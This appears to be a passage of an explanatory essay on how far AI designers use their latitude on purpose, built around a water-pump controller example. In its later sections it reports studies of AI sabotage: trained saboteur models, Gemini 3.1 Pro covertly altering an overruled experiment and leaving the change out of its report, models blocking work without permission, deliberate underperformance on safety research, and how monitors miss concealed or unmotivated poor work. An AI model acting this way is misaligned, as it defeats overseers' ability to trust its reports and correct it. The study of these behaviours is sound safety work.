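Other definitions depend only on what a system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as an agent if people can usefully understand its behaviour as pursuing an objective. Under a later version, a system is an agent if naming an objective makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this version could count the rock as an agent, and that it doesn't help when the behaviour is a single yes-or-no choice. It also wouldn't separate habit from purpose in a designer, because "always uses the same cloud company" is a short description of both. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*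 (2026) agrees with Kenton and colleagues that any notion of goal-directedness has to consider what a system would have done in other circumstances. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem.

### Three designers of the same controller

Suppose three AI systems receive the water company's order. One picks each untested feature by flipping a coin. Another picks whatever was most common in its training data. The third picks the features that will give it the most access to the company's network after installation. All three have the same latitude and happen to deliver controller B.

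| | Random designer | Habitual designer | Effect-seeking designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | high | high | high |
| Directness of impact | depends on the approver | depends on the approver | depends on the approver |
| Goal-directedness | towards passing the tests | towards passing the tests | towards passing the tests and gaining access |
| Long-term planning | none needed | none needed | probably some |
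| Response if the company says it will disconnect the interface | flips a coin | leaves it open | looks for another way in |
| Agent in its choice of untested features, by Kenton and colleagues' definition | no | not by itself | yes |

The effect-seeking designer is the most agentic by Chan and colleagues' list, but all the designers have some agency. Kenton and colleagues' definition separates them more sharply. Latitude alone is not enough to make a designer an agent under either definition, since the random designer has as much latitude as the effect-seeking one.

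Counting open interfaces shows only some of the difference between the three designers. Over 1,000 orders, the random designer would include an open interface in about 500 controllers, while the designers acting from habit and from purpose might each include one in all 1,000. Those two counts stay the same until the interface's effects change, so an experiment that tests for purpose has to vary those effects.

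The habitual designer is not an agent by itself, but Kenton and colleagues also consider how a system came about. An ordinary thermostat wouldn't adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent. But its makers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. Such a system usually doesn't adapt after training, but the training process would have produced a different system in a different environment.

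Suppose a cloud company trains an AI designer on examples that use its own service, to win business. The designer has only a habit of using that service, but the habit serves the company's purpose, and the company would have instilled a different one if it had sold something else. An outsider couldn't tell this habit from one that arose by accident from the training data. In *The Invisible Hand*, Google's dominance among speech recognition programs could simply reflect how many examples online use its service.

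A language model can also respond to new information without retraining, by reading the request. If someone tells it that the network cable will be cut and it leaves out the interface, it seems to meet the definition by itself. But it may only be copying engineers who left out interfaces in similar situations. A system that learns from people who choose things for their effects can become sensitive to those effects too, so habit and purpose aren't always separate. Customers often want this sensitivity. A designer that adds a second sensor because a jammed one would flood a street is also consequence-sensitive, and the water company should worry only if the designer also responds to effects that benefit somebody else.

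### Training that never rewards consequences

If agency comes partly from how a system is created, developers might be able to prevent it by changing that process. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* for Scientist AI, a design Bengio and others proposed in 2025. They worry about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified, and trace it to two sources. First, models that learn to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives. Second, developers often go on to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the kinds of answers evaluators prefer when comparing them, so the model earns its reward through its effect on the evaluators.

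The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, such as "this pump will keep running if its pressure sensor jams". Its training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of the training may reward, penalize, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers, whether real, predicted or only desired. This applies to the choice between saved versions of the model as well as to the training score.

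The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, just as a weather forecaster can predict that a storm warning will empty the beaches without gaining anything from that.

The system works in stages:

1. A program converts the source material into statements and marks each as either a direct observation or a record that somebody made a claim. For example, a brochure that calls a pump safe is evidence only that the brochure made the claim. Whether the pump is safe remains something to infer.
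2. Training moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining a broad set of starting beliefs with this fixed collection of statements.
3. When somebody asks a question, a guardrail withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too far.
4. If people later observe what an answer led to, they may add the observation to the data for a future training run, but only as an ordinary record.

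Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would take many coordinated errors, such as a long series of false assurances that all support the same hidden plan. They argue that Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare, and that training has no signal that would favour them. Their theorem states that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C should both be small, but their conclusion depends on these values, and they haven't measured either in a trained system.

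They also assume that nobody has chosen the starting beliefs or the data to steer the result, and that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions. They state what converting the source material must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Developers also couldn't build the Predictor by adapting an existing language model.

The safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile questions or interactions between several Predictors. It also doesn't cover the safety of agents built around a Predictor, which is the most important exclusion for design work. A Predictor only judges statements, so engineers would need another program to propose controllers and choose among the good ones, and that program would then have the latitude. This would be an improvement if the program followed simple rules that people could inspect. If it used an ordinary language model to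 propose the controllers, the model's habits, and any aims it had, would again influence the design. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't.

Even an honest system may have to choose between forecasts. Suppose the water company's managers will install a controller if the system forecasts that they will, and drop it if the system forecasts that they won't. Either forecast would be accurate, but they lead to different outcomes. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the safer forecast. Their Predictor is meant to have no preferences, but somebody still has to decide what it does when several answers are equally good.

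### Tests, approval and sales as training signals

Bengio and colleagues would rule out most of the signals that AI designers learn from. How far a signal departs from their condition depends on where the reward comes from.

| What training rewards | Which effects influence the reward | What this could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a fixed simulated test | results inside the simulation | exploiting gaps in the test |
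| Approval from a person who reads the design | the reader's reaction | designs and reports that look convincing |
| Sales, renewals or ratings after installation | what customers do later | features that keep customers dependent |

Rewarding the designer for passing a simulated test comes closest to meeting the condition. Strictly, it still fails, because the simulation predicts what the pump would do in use, and the condition forbids rewards for predicted consequences. But a fixed test gives the same score whatever happens to the real pump, so the designer gains nothing from effects that the simulation leaves out. The danger is that the designer will neglect these effects, as in the omitted-attribute theorem, rather than pursue them.

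Human approval fails the condition because the reward depends on changing what a person thinks. Training could therefore favour the clean, professional look that practitioners say makes reviewers less careful. But the reward depends only on the reviewer's reaction. A reviewer who never checks the network interface gives the same approval with or without it, so this training puts no direct pressure on what the interface does years later.

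Rewards from sales or renewals do depend on the installed pump. Suppose a vendor has two versions of a designer whose controllers do equally well on every test. One version writes readable firmware, and 60% of its customers order again. The other locks the chip, and 80% order again because they can't adjust their controller. If the vendor keeps the version with more repeat orders, it has selected for locked chips, even if nobody there knows that the chips are the reason. Bengio and colleagues' condition forbids this because it also covers the choice between versions.

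Failing the condition doesn't make a designer an agent. Drexler argues that reinforcement learning systems don't seek their rewards and needn't produce agents. The reward shapes behaviour during training, and the result may be a fixed habit. In the vendor's case, the designer could include the locked chip out of habit while the vendor's selection process adapts to customers. A system that learned a general strategy for keeping customers would be more worrying, because it could find ways to keep them that the vendor had never rewarded.

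Researchers don't know how often training produces such strategies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems is still limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret. It also warns that good behaviour is becoming a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, because behaving well may be useful to a system with bad aims.

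### Does it matter whether there is an agent?

One response is that only the effects matter. If controller B lets an intruder into the water company's network, the intruder gets in whether the designer chose that design at random, out of habit or on purpose. On this view, the company should assess the controller and need not decide whether the designer is an agent.

This is right about any single controller, but it matters less for the company's next step. Suppose the remote interface, the cloud connection and a service port are all untested, and each could provide a way into the network. The random designer leaves each one open with probability one half. The habitual designer always leaves the remote interface open and the others closed. The effect-seeking designer uses whichever is available. The company secures the features one at a time as it discovers each problem.

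| Features the company has secured | Random designer | Habitual designer | Effect-seeking designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Remote interface | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Remote interface and cloud connection | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the chance that the designer's next controller has a way in. Before the company secures anything, the designers differ little, and the random designer is dangerous even though it has no aims. After the company secures the interface, the habitual designer is safe, but the effect-seeking designer is exactly as dangerous as before. A company that treated all its designers as habitual would stop securing its systems too early with the other two.

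The opposing argument is that calling the designer a tool hides who chose the untested features. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" partly to counter the common view that the developers of an algorithmic system have full control over what it does. They write that if people rule out agency in AI systems from the start, nobody will notice when people hand their own agency over to those systems. *Math for AI safety* similarly criticizes the old habit of assuming that a goal can belong only to the human operator. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says that the goal came from another AI agent. Unlike a designer whose work needs approval, however, those agents could act directly.

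Calling the designer an agent can also hide the decisions of the people who build and sell it. Chan and colleagues discuss critics who call AI agency a myth that conceals those decisions. They agree that people must remain responsible, but don't think that requires denying agency. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is clearly an agent.

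Kenton and colleagues' definition applies to particular choices and particular effects, so it doesn't have to give one answer for a whole system. A single designer might name its variables at random, pick the cloud company out of habit and add a second sensor because of what happens when the first one jams. It would be an agent only in its choice of the sensor, and evidence that it had an aim there would do little to explain why it left the interface open. Calling the whole designer a "tool" or an "agent" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the user decided everything or that the designer chose everything for a reason.

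## How could one tell whether a designer uses its latitude on purpose?

To find out whether a designer is consequence-sensitive, an experimenter can change the effects of its choices and see whether its designs change. With a language model, the experimenter can do this by changing only the order's description of the controller's future, without rebuilding a water network.

### One order, two descriptions

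The experiment has four steps:

1. Write an order with fixed acceptance criteria, such as the water company's limits on pressure, power and cost.
2. Write two descriptions of what will follow. In one, the company connects the controller to its main network. In the other, a technician removes the network cable before installation.
3. Send each version of the order to the designer many times, in separate sessions, so that no attempt affects another.
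4. Count how often one unmeasured property appears in each group, such as an interface that runs any program sent to it. The person counting shouldn't know which description each design came from.

The descriptions can also differ in who will use the controller. An AI system can answer the same order a thousand times without remembering earlier orders or charging for each design. Human engineers would do both, so they would be poor subjects for this experiment.

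If the open interface is clearly more common in one group, the designer's choice depends on the description. But this doesn't show that the designer has a goal. Devices on large networks may have had open interfaces more often in its training data, and a designer that copied this pattern would produce the same difference even if it had no use for the access.

### How many designs the experiment needs

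Any two groups of designs will differ a little by chance. Suppose the experimenter accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of designs needed for each description is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Detecting a rise in flawed designs from 20% to 27% takes 7.85 × 0.357 / 0.0049, or about 570 designs for each description.

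| Rate under one description | Rate under the other | Designs needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 27% | 570 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Small shifts and rare flaws therefore take a lot of testing to detect, even though they can be important when thousands of customers use the same designer.

The formula also assumes that each design is a separate piece of evidence. Repeated attempts by one language model often behave identically, and 570 identical designs provide little more evidence than one. A better test would use many different orders, each sent a few times under both descriptions. Using the same orders in both groups also cancels out differences in difficulty.

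### Why the property has to come first

The experimenter should name the property before looking at the designs. Testing all 20 of the firmware's open choices for a difference at the 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one false positive, if the choices were independent.

The usual correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 properties, each test then uses the 0.25% level, and detecting a rise from 20% to 27% takes about 1,090 designs for each description instead of 570. Another option is to search one batch of designs freely for differences, then test only those differences on a new batch.

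The main obstacle is that somebody has to define every property and measure it in every design, and there are far too many free properties for that. The number of designs needed is a smaller problem, because it grows slowly as the threshold gets stricter. Even a million properties would require only about 2,900 designs for each description.

A more practical approach is to start with an effect that would worry the approver. If the company fears an intrusion into its network, it can list the ways into the network that a controller might provide and count them. The experiment then tests for one suspected aim and is unlikely to reveal one that nobody suspected.

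### Code for politically sensitive customers

The closest real study is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anyone can download the model, so CrowdStrike could run it without any filters that DeepSeek's own app might add.

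The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. The standing instruction told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, to which they added phrases about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They tested 121 versions of the instruction and sent each task five times under each version, giving 250 responses per version and 30,250 in total. Another language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

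When the instruction had no added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the added phrase said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were, a relative rise of 43%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail, while Western models almost always wrote it.

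The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 250 responses in each group, an experiment has only about a 59% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and across 121 versions about six comparisons would pass the 5% level by luck. CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this, and the Tibet result wouldn't pass a corrected threshold. The consistent direction of the politically sensitive phrases' effects is better evidence. The total of 121 versions would be consistent with each of these phrases appearing in 12 versions, or 3,000 responses, which would be plenty to detect an effect of this size. But CrowdStrike gives a vulnerability rate for only one combination.

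The scoring adds some uncertainty, since the scoring model matched a human's judgment of whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled responses. Errors equally common in both groups would mostly hide a real difference between them, but errors that depended on the added phrase could create a false one.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests a different explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training to meet those rules may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities. That association may then have affected its code. If so, DeepSeek-R1 is a habitual designer whose habit depends on who the customer is, and some customers get worse code without anyone necessarily intending it.

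CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in findings about insecure code, and it published the study on its own website. There doesn't seem to be a published independent replication, and newer models have replaced DeepSeek-R1.

### Differences that come from wording

Any change to a prompt might affect the code, even if it adds no information about the customer. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that particular parts of a prompt's sentences, and their position, significantly affect how often openly available models write insecure code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that tiny random changes to prompts can also lead to vulnerable code.

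A paired experiment therefore needs a third group whose description contains a meaningless change, such as a different reference number for the order. If that change shifts the rate of open interfaces by five points, a five-point shift between the original two descriptions is little evidence that the designer responded to their meaning. Writing each description in several ways would also help, because an effect of the meaning should persist when the wording changes.

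*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this type. The researchers gave programming puzzles to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, along with a description of the developer the model was assisting. The 18 descriptions varied in nationality, gender and experience, and a neutral prompt served as the baseline. The models wrote over 35,000 programs.

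The descriptions often showed up in the models' text, for example as a greeting in the developer's supposed language, but they had less effect on the code. Gemini's accuracy fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS's rose by 3.4% to 5.7% under every description. Differences in maintainability and style were negligible, and security flaws did not vary systematically with the description.

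The GPT-OSS result shows why a neutral prompt isn't enough of a control. All 18 descriptions raised accuracy, so the cause may be the presence of a description rather than what it says about the person. The security result is reassuring about those two models and those puzzles. But Gupta and colleagues didn't use political subjects, and short puzzle programs have fewer places for a security flaw than a web application with passwords and payments, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts CrowdStrike's.

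### Separating an association from an aim

An experimenter can help separate a learned association from a response to consequences by writing more descriptions, some that share words but differ in consequences and others that share consequences but differ in words. The table shows what three imaginary designers might do. The associating designer includes an open interface whenever the order mentions the company's network, and the effect-seeking designer includes one whenever it would give the designer access.

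| What the order says about the controller | Gives access to other computers | Random designer | Associating designer | Effect-seeking designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the company's network | yes | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Stays off the company's network | no | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Shares a cable with the office computers | yes | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Runs alone in a sealed cabinet | no | 50% | 20% | 10% |

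An experimenter who used only the first and last descriptions would see a large difference with both the associating and the effect-seeking designer, so couldn't tell the two designers apart. The middle two descriptions separate them, because in those the words and the consequences point in opposite directions.

Even the last column doesn't show that the aim is a bad one, because a designer trying to help would also include the interface when there is a network. Remote control is useful to the water company only if the controller has a connection. To distinguish helpfulness from an aim of the designer's own, the order can add that nobody at the company will ever operate the pump remotely. A helpful designer should then leave the interface out under all four descriptions. Another check is to tell the designer that the company will block the interface, and see whether its designs include a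 different way into the network more often, as the effect-seeking designer's would.

These results would be strong evidence of consequence-sensitivity, even if the model had learned the pattern by copying people who pursue goals.

### Looking for saboteurs without a list of properties

An auditor can also search a model's behaviour broadly instead of measuring one property. Researchers test such searches by training some models to have a bad goal and asking an auditor to identify them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of this kind at Anthropic, using a format they credit to Marks and colleagues (2025).

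They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned from examples to damage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, and two were harmless. These three did about as well as the others on standard tests of ability, so a customer relying on those tests would have accepted all five. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Bowman, who does this job for Anthropic's real releases, then had two hours to judge the results.

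Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was one, and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other bad behaviour. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A paired experiment that compares only average rates could miss a rare but deliberate pattern in the same way.

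The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, and some wrote down their aim while reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues list subtler poor work and deliberate concealment as problems for future research. Even the harmless models sometimes made mistakes that an AI grader counted as possible subtle sabotage, so one flawed design is almost no evidence that the designer acted on purpose.

### A simulated research project

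Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested 12 models, none trained to sabotage anything, 20 times each in one scenario. The model worked as a research assistant on a fictional project at an AI company, where the project's staff had overruled its objection to an experiment.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of its 20 runs while presenting it as normal. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 took a covert unauthorized step in one run, and the other ten models took none in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

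The evidence of purpose here is stronger than a difference between two rates. In the clearest case, Gemini described in its written reasoning a plan to intervene without the team noticing. Gemini left the change out of its report and admitted it only when a colleague asked direct questions. Lynch and colleagues also consider what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar scenarios, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an action.

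Unlike a designer that only submits drawings, these models could change the experiment directly. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn against ranking models by the results. Two of the five authors, including Hughes, work at Anthropic, which competes with Google.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

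The paired experiment measures a designer's response to consequences only if the designer takes the descriptions seriously. A designer that concludes nobody will build any of the controllers has no reason to treat the two descriptions differently, however much it would care about the effects of a real installation.

A test that finds no difference can also miss a real one. If the water company collects 570 designs for each description and finds open interfaces in 20% of both groups, the true rates could still differ by up to about 4.6 percentage points. A model that never sabotaged the work in 20 runs could still do so in up to 14% of runs. Comparing open interfaces also doesn't measure differences in locked chips, or cover descriptions that nobody tried.

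### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write much of its own code and research, so it has a direct interest in knowing whether they slant that work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers a model that deliberately does poor AI safety research because good research might lead to restrictions on the model. Such a model might write faulty or slow code, pursue unpromising ideas or report false conclusions. Each act could look like ordinary incompetence, but it would take many of them to do serious damage.

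The report rates the overall risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible". This rating concerns catastrophic outcomes, so it doesn't show that the models never slant their work. Anthropic also rates how much each piece of evidence contributes to its conclusion about deliberately poor research.

| Evidence | Weight Anthropic gives it |
|---|---|
| Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 found the model unlikely to act often on goals of this kind | strong |
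| People take part in and review all critical parts of the research | weak |
| Monitoring would probably catch a model that discussed its plan in its reasoning or output | weak |
| Training on coding tasks with checkable answers discourages poor work | weak |

Most of the case therefore depends on the assessment of the model's goals. Treutlein and colleagues tested a lighter version of that process and it worked, but the saboteurs in their test didn't hide. Deliberate poor work that resembles ordinary mistakes is harder to detect. Anthropic accepts that a model might do such work without mentioning it in its reasoning when the opportunity is simple enough.

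Anthropic also says it isn't confident that it could detect the problem by comparing a model's performance across research areas, because the areas differ in difficulty and in the tools they use. A paired experiment avoids these differences by keeping the task the same and changing only the description, but it works only if the model believes the description.

METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the same argument. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

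Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card covering Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, that monitoring had found no deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception, but that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

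Such findings are only as reliable as the monitoring behind them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access about 141,000 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a later review discovered it. He accepts that Anthropic would probably catch a model that consciously did poor work, at least over time. He is less confident that it would catch a model that does poor work because it lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. Such a model needs no plan, so its reasoning may contain nothing for a monitor to find.

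## How can the latitude be narrowed, and at what cost?

A water company can guard against the next open interface without knowing why its designer chose the last one. It can measure more of each design, weaken the search that produces designs, or change how developers train the designer and how many designers work on the order. Each option has drawbacks, and removing all latitude would be the wrong goal because the company would also lose the benefit of the designer's knowledge, as it did when it fixed one motor size for every site.

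### Adding one more criterion

If controller B's jammed sensor floods a street, the company will probably add a test with a dead sensor, but the locked chip, the cloud account and the interface would remain untested.

When properties share a budget, a new test can also reduce the properties that remain untested. In the nine-unit example, a customer who accepts any strength of at least 4 gets a part worth 5.16 from a conscientious designer, who splits the other five units evenly between maintainability and failure margin. If the customer then requires a maintainability of 5, the same designer has no units left for failure margin, and the part's value falls to 4.24. Requiring a maintainability of 2 would have left the conscientious designer's part unchanged and stopped a careless designer from providing no maintainability at all.

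Some criteria close many gaps at once by forbidding everything that isn't on a list. For example, the company could require that the controller send only its log over the network, and only to an address that the company sets. This rules out every other message, including kinds that nobody has thought of. A finite test can't confirm that the controller complies with the rule, but the company can enforce it with a firewall that blocks all other traffic. But the rule also blocks useful messages, such as a warning that the motor is overheating.

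### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof is a computer-checkable mathematical argument that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. It can establish things that testing can't. For example, a controller whose clock runs out just after 1,000 hours could pass a 1,000-hour test, but nobody could prove that it holds the pressure indefinitely.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something the engineer needs. Suppose an engineer needs a program that sorts pressure readings from lowest to highest, and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and so does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. The engineer can rule these out by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same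 readings as the input. Each input then has only one correct output, but many different programs can produce it. They may be fast or slow, readable or not, and one of them could send a copy of the readings to somebody else.

A proof for the pump would also need assumptions. An engineer might prove that the controller keeps the pressure within 5% of the target as long as the sensor's reading is accurate to 1%. Controller B could meet that specification, but once the sensor jams, the assumption is false and the proof no longer guarantees anything. The proof would also depend on a mathematical model of the hardware, and a standard model of a digital chip would leave out the physical effects that made Thompson's evolved circuit work.

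A more detailed specification leaves the designer less latitude, but someone has to write the added detail. Anyone who wrote a specification detailed enough to leave no latitude would in effect be designing the thing themselves.

### Parts that nobody asked for

Aviation has a more general way of dealing with extras. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration began work with industry and other agencies on a small set of properties that would justify approving any piece of aircraft equipment. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA document that isn't official guidance, explains the three they settled on:

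- Intent means that the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people concerned actually need.
- Correctness means that the product does what the record requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product that the record doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

A formal proof can help establish Correctness, but Holloway notes that a product can have Correctness without Intent when it does what the record requires but the record is wrong. Innocuity concerns what lies outside the record. The impact of anything outside the record is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, a systematic study of how the product could fail and what would follow.

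Holloway gives two reasons for allowing unrequested parts, although banning them all would be a simpler rule. Manufacturers often reuse an existing component when they need only some of its functions, and engineers make choices during development that create requirements nobody wrote at the start.

An assessor who wanted to argue that controller B is innocuous could work in four steps:

1. Trace every part of the controller, including each routine in the firmware, to a line in the company's requirements. The parts that trace to nothing are the extras. In B, these include the routine that runs any program sent with the password.
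2. List the ways in which the pump could cause harm, such as bursting a pipe or cutting off a hospital's water.
3. Check whether each extra could contribute to any of these harms, alone or together with the required parts. The open interface could, because an intruder's program could raise the target pressure.
4. Limit the effects of any part that the assessor can't examine, such as a bought-in network chip. For example, a mechanical relief valve can open at a safe pressure whatever the electronics do.

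Holloway's rules support the last two steps. They require the safety assessment to cover the whole product, partly because assessing the extras alone would miss their interactions with the required parts. Where the assessor can't analyse a part directly, identifying limits on it is enough.

The argument is hardest to make for unfamiliar designs. Tracing parts to requirements works only if the design has separate parts with known purposes, and perhaps nobody knows why an AI system wrote a particular routine. Thompson's circuit, for example, depended on a few cells that looked unnecessary because they had no path to the output. The assessor also has to foresee the harms in step 2, and Holloway warns that engineers have more often underestimated than overestimated the range of conditions a product may meet.

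Innocuity covers only the safety of parts that exist. Controller B's locked chip is a nuisance but probably not a hazard, so it could pass. The missing second sensor would have to be caught under Intent, since the record must include every need that the safety assessment identifies.

Nobody has shown conclusively that the three properties are enough. Holloway reports that the group had challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still shouldn't fly, and nobody had done so. The group also tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies in 2018 showed that this approach had deficiencies. The group then turned to explicit arguments instead, which an approver must judge case by case.

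Innocuity can be easier to establish than Intent or Correctness. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The network's assessors couldn't fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because they couldn't be sure that the data were representative, but they did establish Innocuity by arguing that the monitor would do no harm. Daw and Holloway also argue that the three properties suit other industries, since only a few phrases in their definitions are specific to aircraft.

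### Picking a good design instead of the best one

Measuring more does not weaken the designer's search. Quantilizers, which Cross and colleagues recommend, are instead meant to keep the search from reaching the strangest designs. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, for example one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

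For the pump, the ordinary designs might be the controllers that competent engineers would produce for this order. Let D(d) be the probability that an engineer produces design d, and Q(d) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows,

Q(d) ≤ D(d) / q.

The quantilizer either discards a design or keeps it and multiplies its probability by at most 1/q, so that the remaining probabilities add up to one. If h(d) ≥ 0 is the harm that design d does, the expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from an ordinary design. This bound holds even if nobody can measure h or knows what it includes. For example, if 1 ordinary design in 100,000 hides a serious defect, the probability that the quantilizer picks a defective one is at most 1/(100,000q).

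| Where the design comes from | Chance of a serious defect | Ordinary designs per pick, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary design | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Top 10% | at most 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Top 1% | at most 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Top 0.1% | at most 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Top 0.001% | no guarantee | 100,000 |

These are worst cases, in which every defective design scores well enough to reach the top group. If the defect is unrelated to the score, the chance stays at 1 in 100,000 in every row. A maximizer has no such limit, because it picks the highest-scoring design however rare it is.

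The same reasoning covers ordinary acceptance tests. If the company tests randomly chosen ordinary designs until one passes, and one in 50 passes, the chance that it has a serious defect is at most 50 times the ordinary rate. A strict test therefore gives a weaker guarantee about unmeasured properties than a lenient one. There is no such guarantee for a strong optimizer's designs, because they aren't drawn from the ordinary ones.

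The guarantee is useful only for rare problems. If 10% of ordinary controllers have a single sensor, and the company picks at random from the cheapest 10%, every candidate may have a single sensor, so the quantilizer can still lose an ordinary safeguard, just as a maximizer would. According to Carey, quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score tends to overstate a design's value, but when the score understates it, either plain imitation or plain optimization gives a better one.

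Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If 1,000 companies would have about a 1% chance of any serious defect among them with ordinary designs, then up to one serious defect would be expected if each ordered a separate design from the top 1%.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the ordinary behaviour and a deliberately poor score. In one task, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and an optimizer learned to fall over instead of hopping. The quantilizers outperformed the optimizers in all three tasks, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. In practice, the quantilizer only approximates the distribution it is supposed to copy, which adds errors.

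### How many designs to try

A common shortcut is best-of-n sampling, which generates n designs and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the chosen design has a serious defect is at most n times the rate for a single design, because the chosen design can be defective only if at least one of the n is. With n = 100, this limit is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1%.

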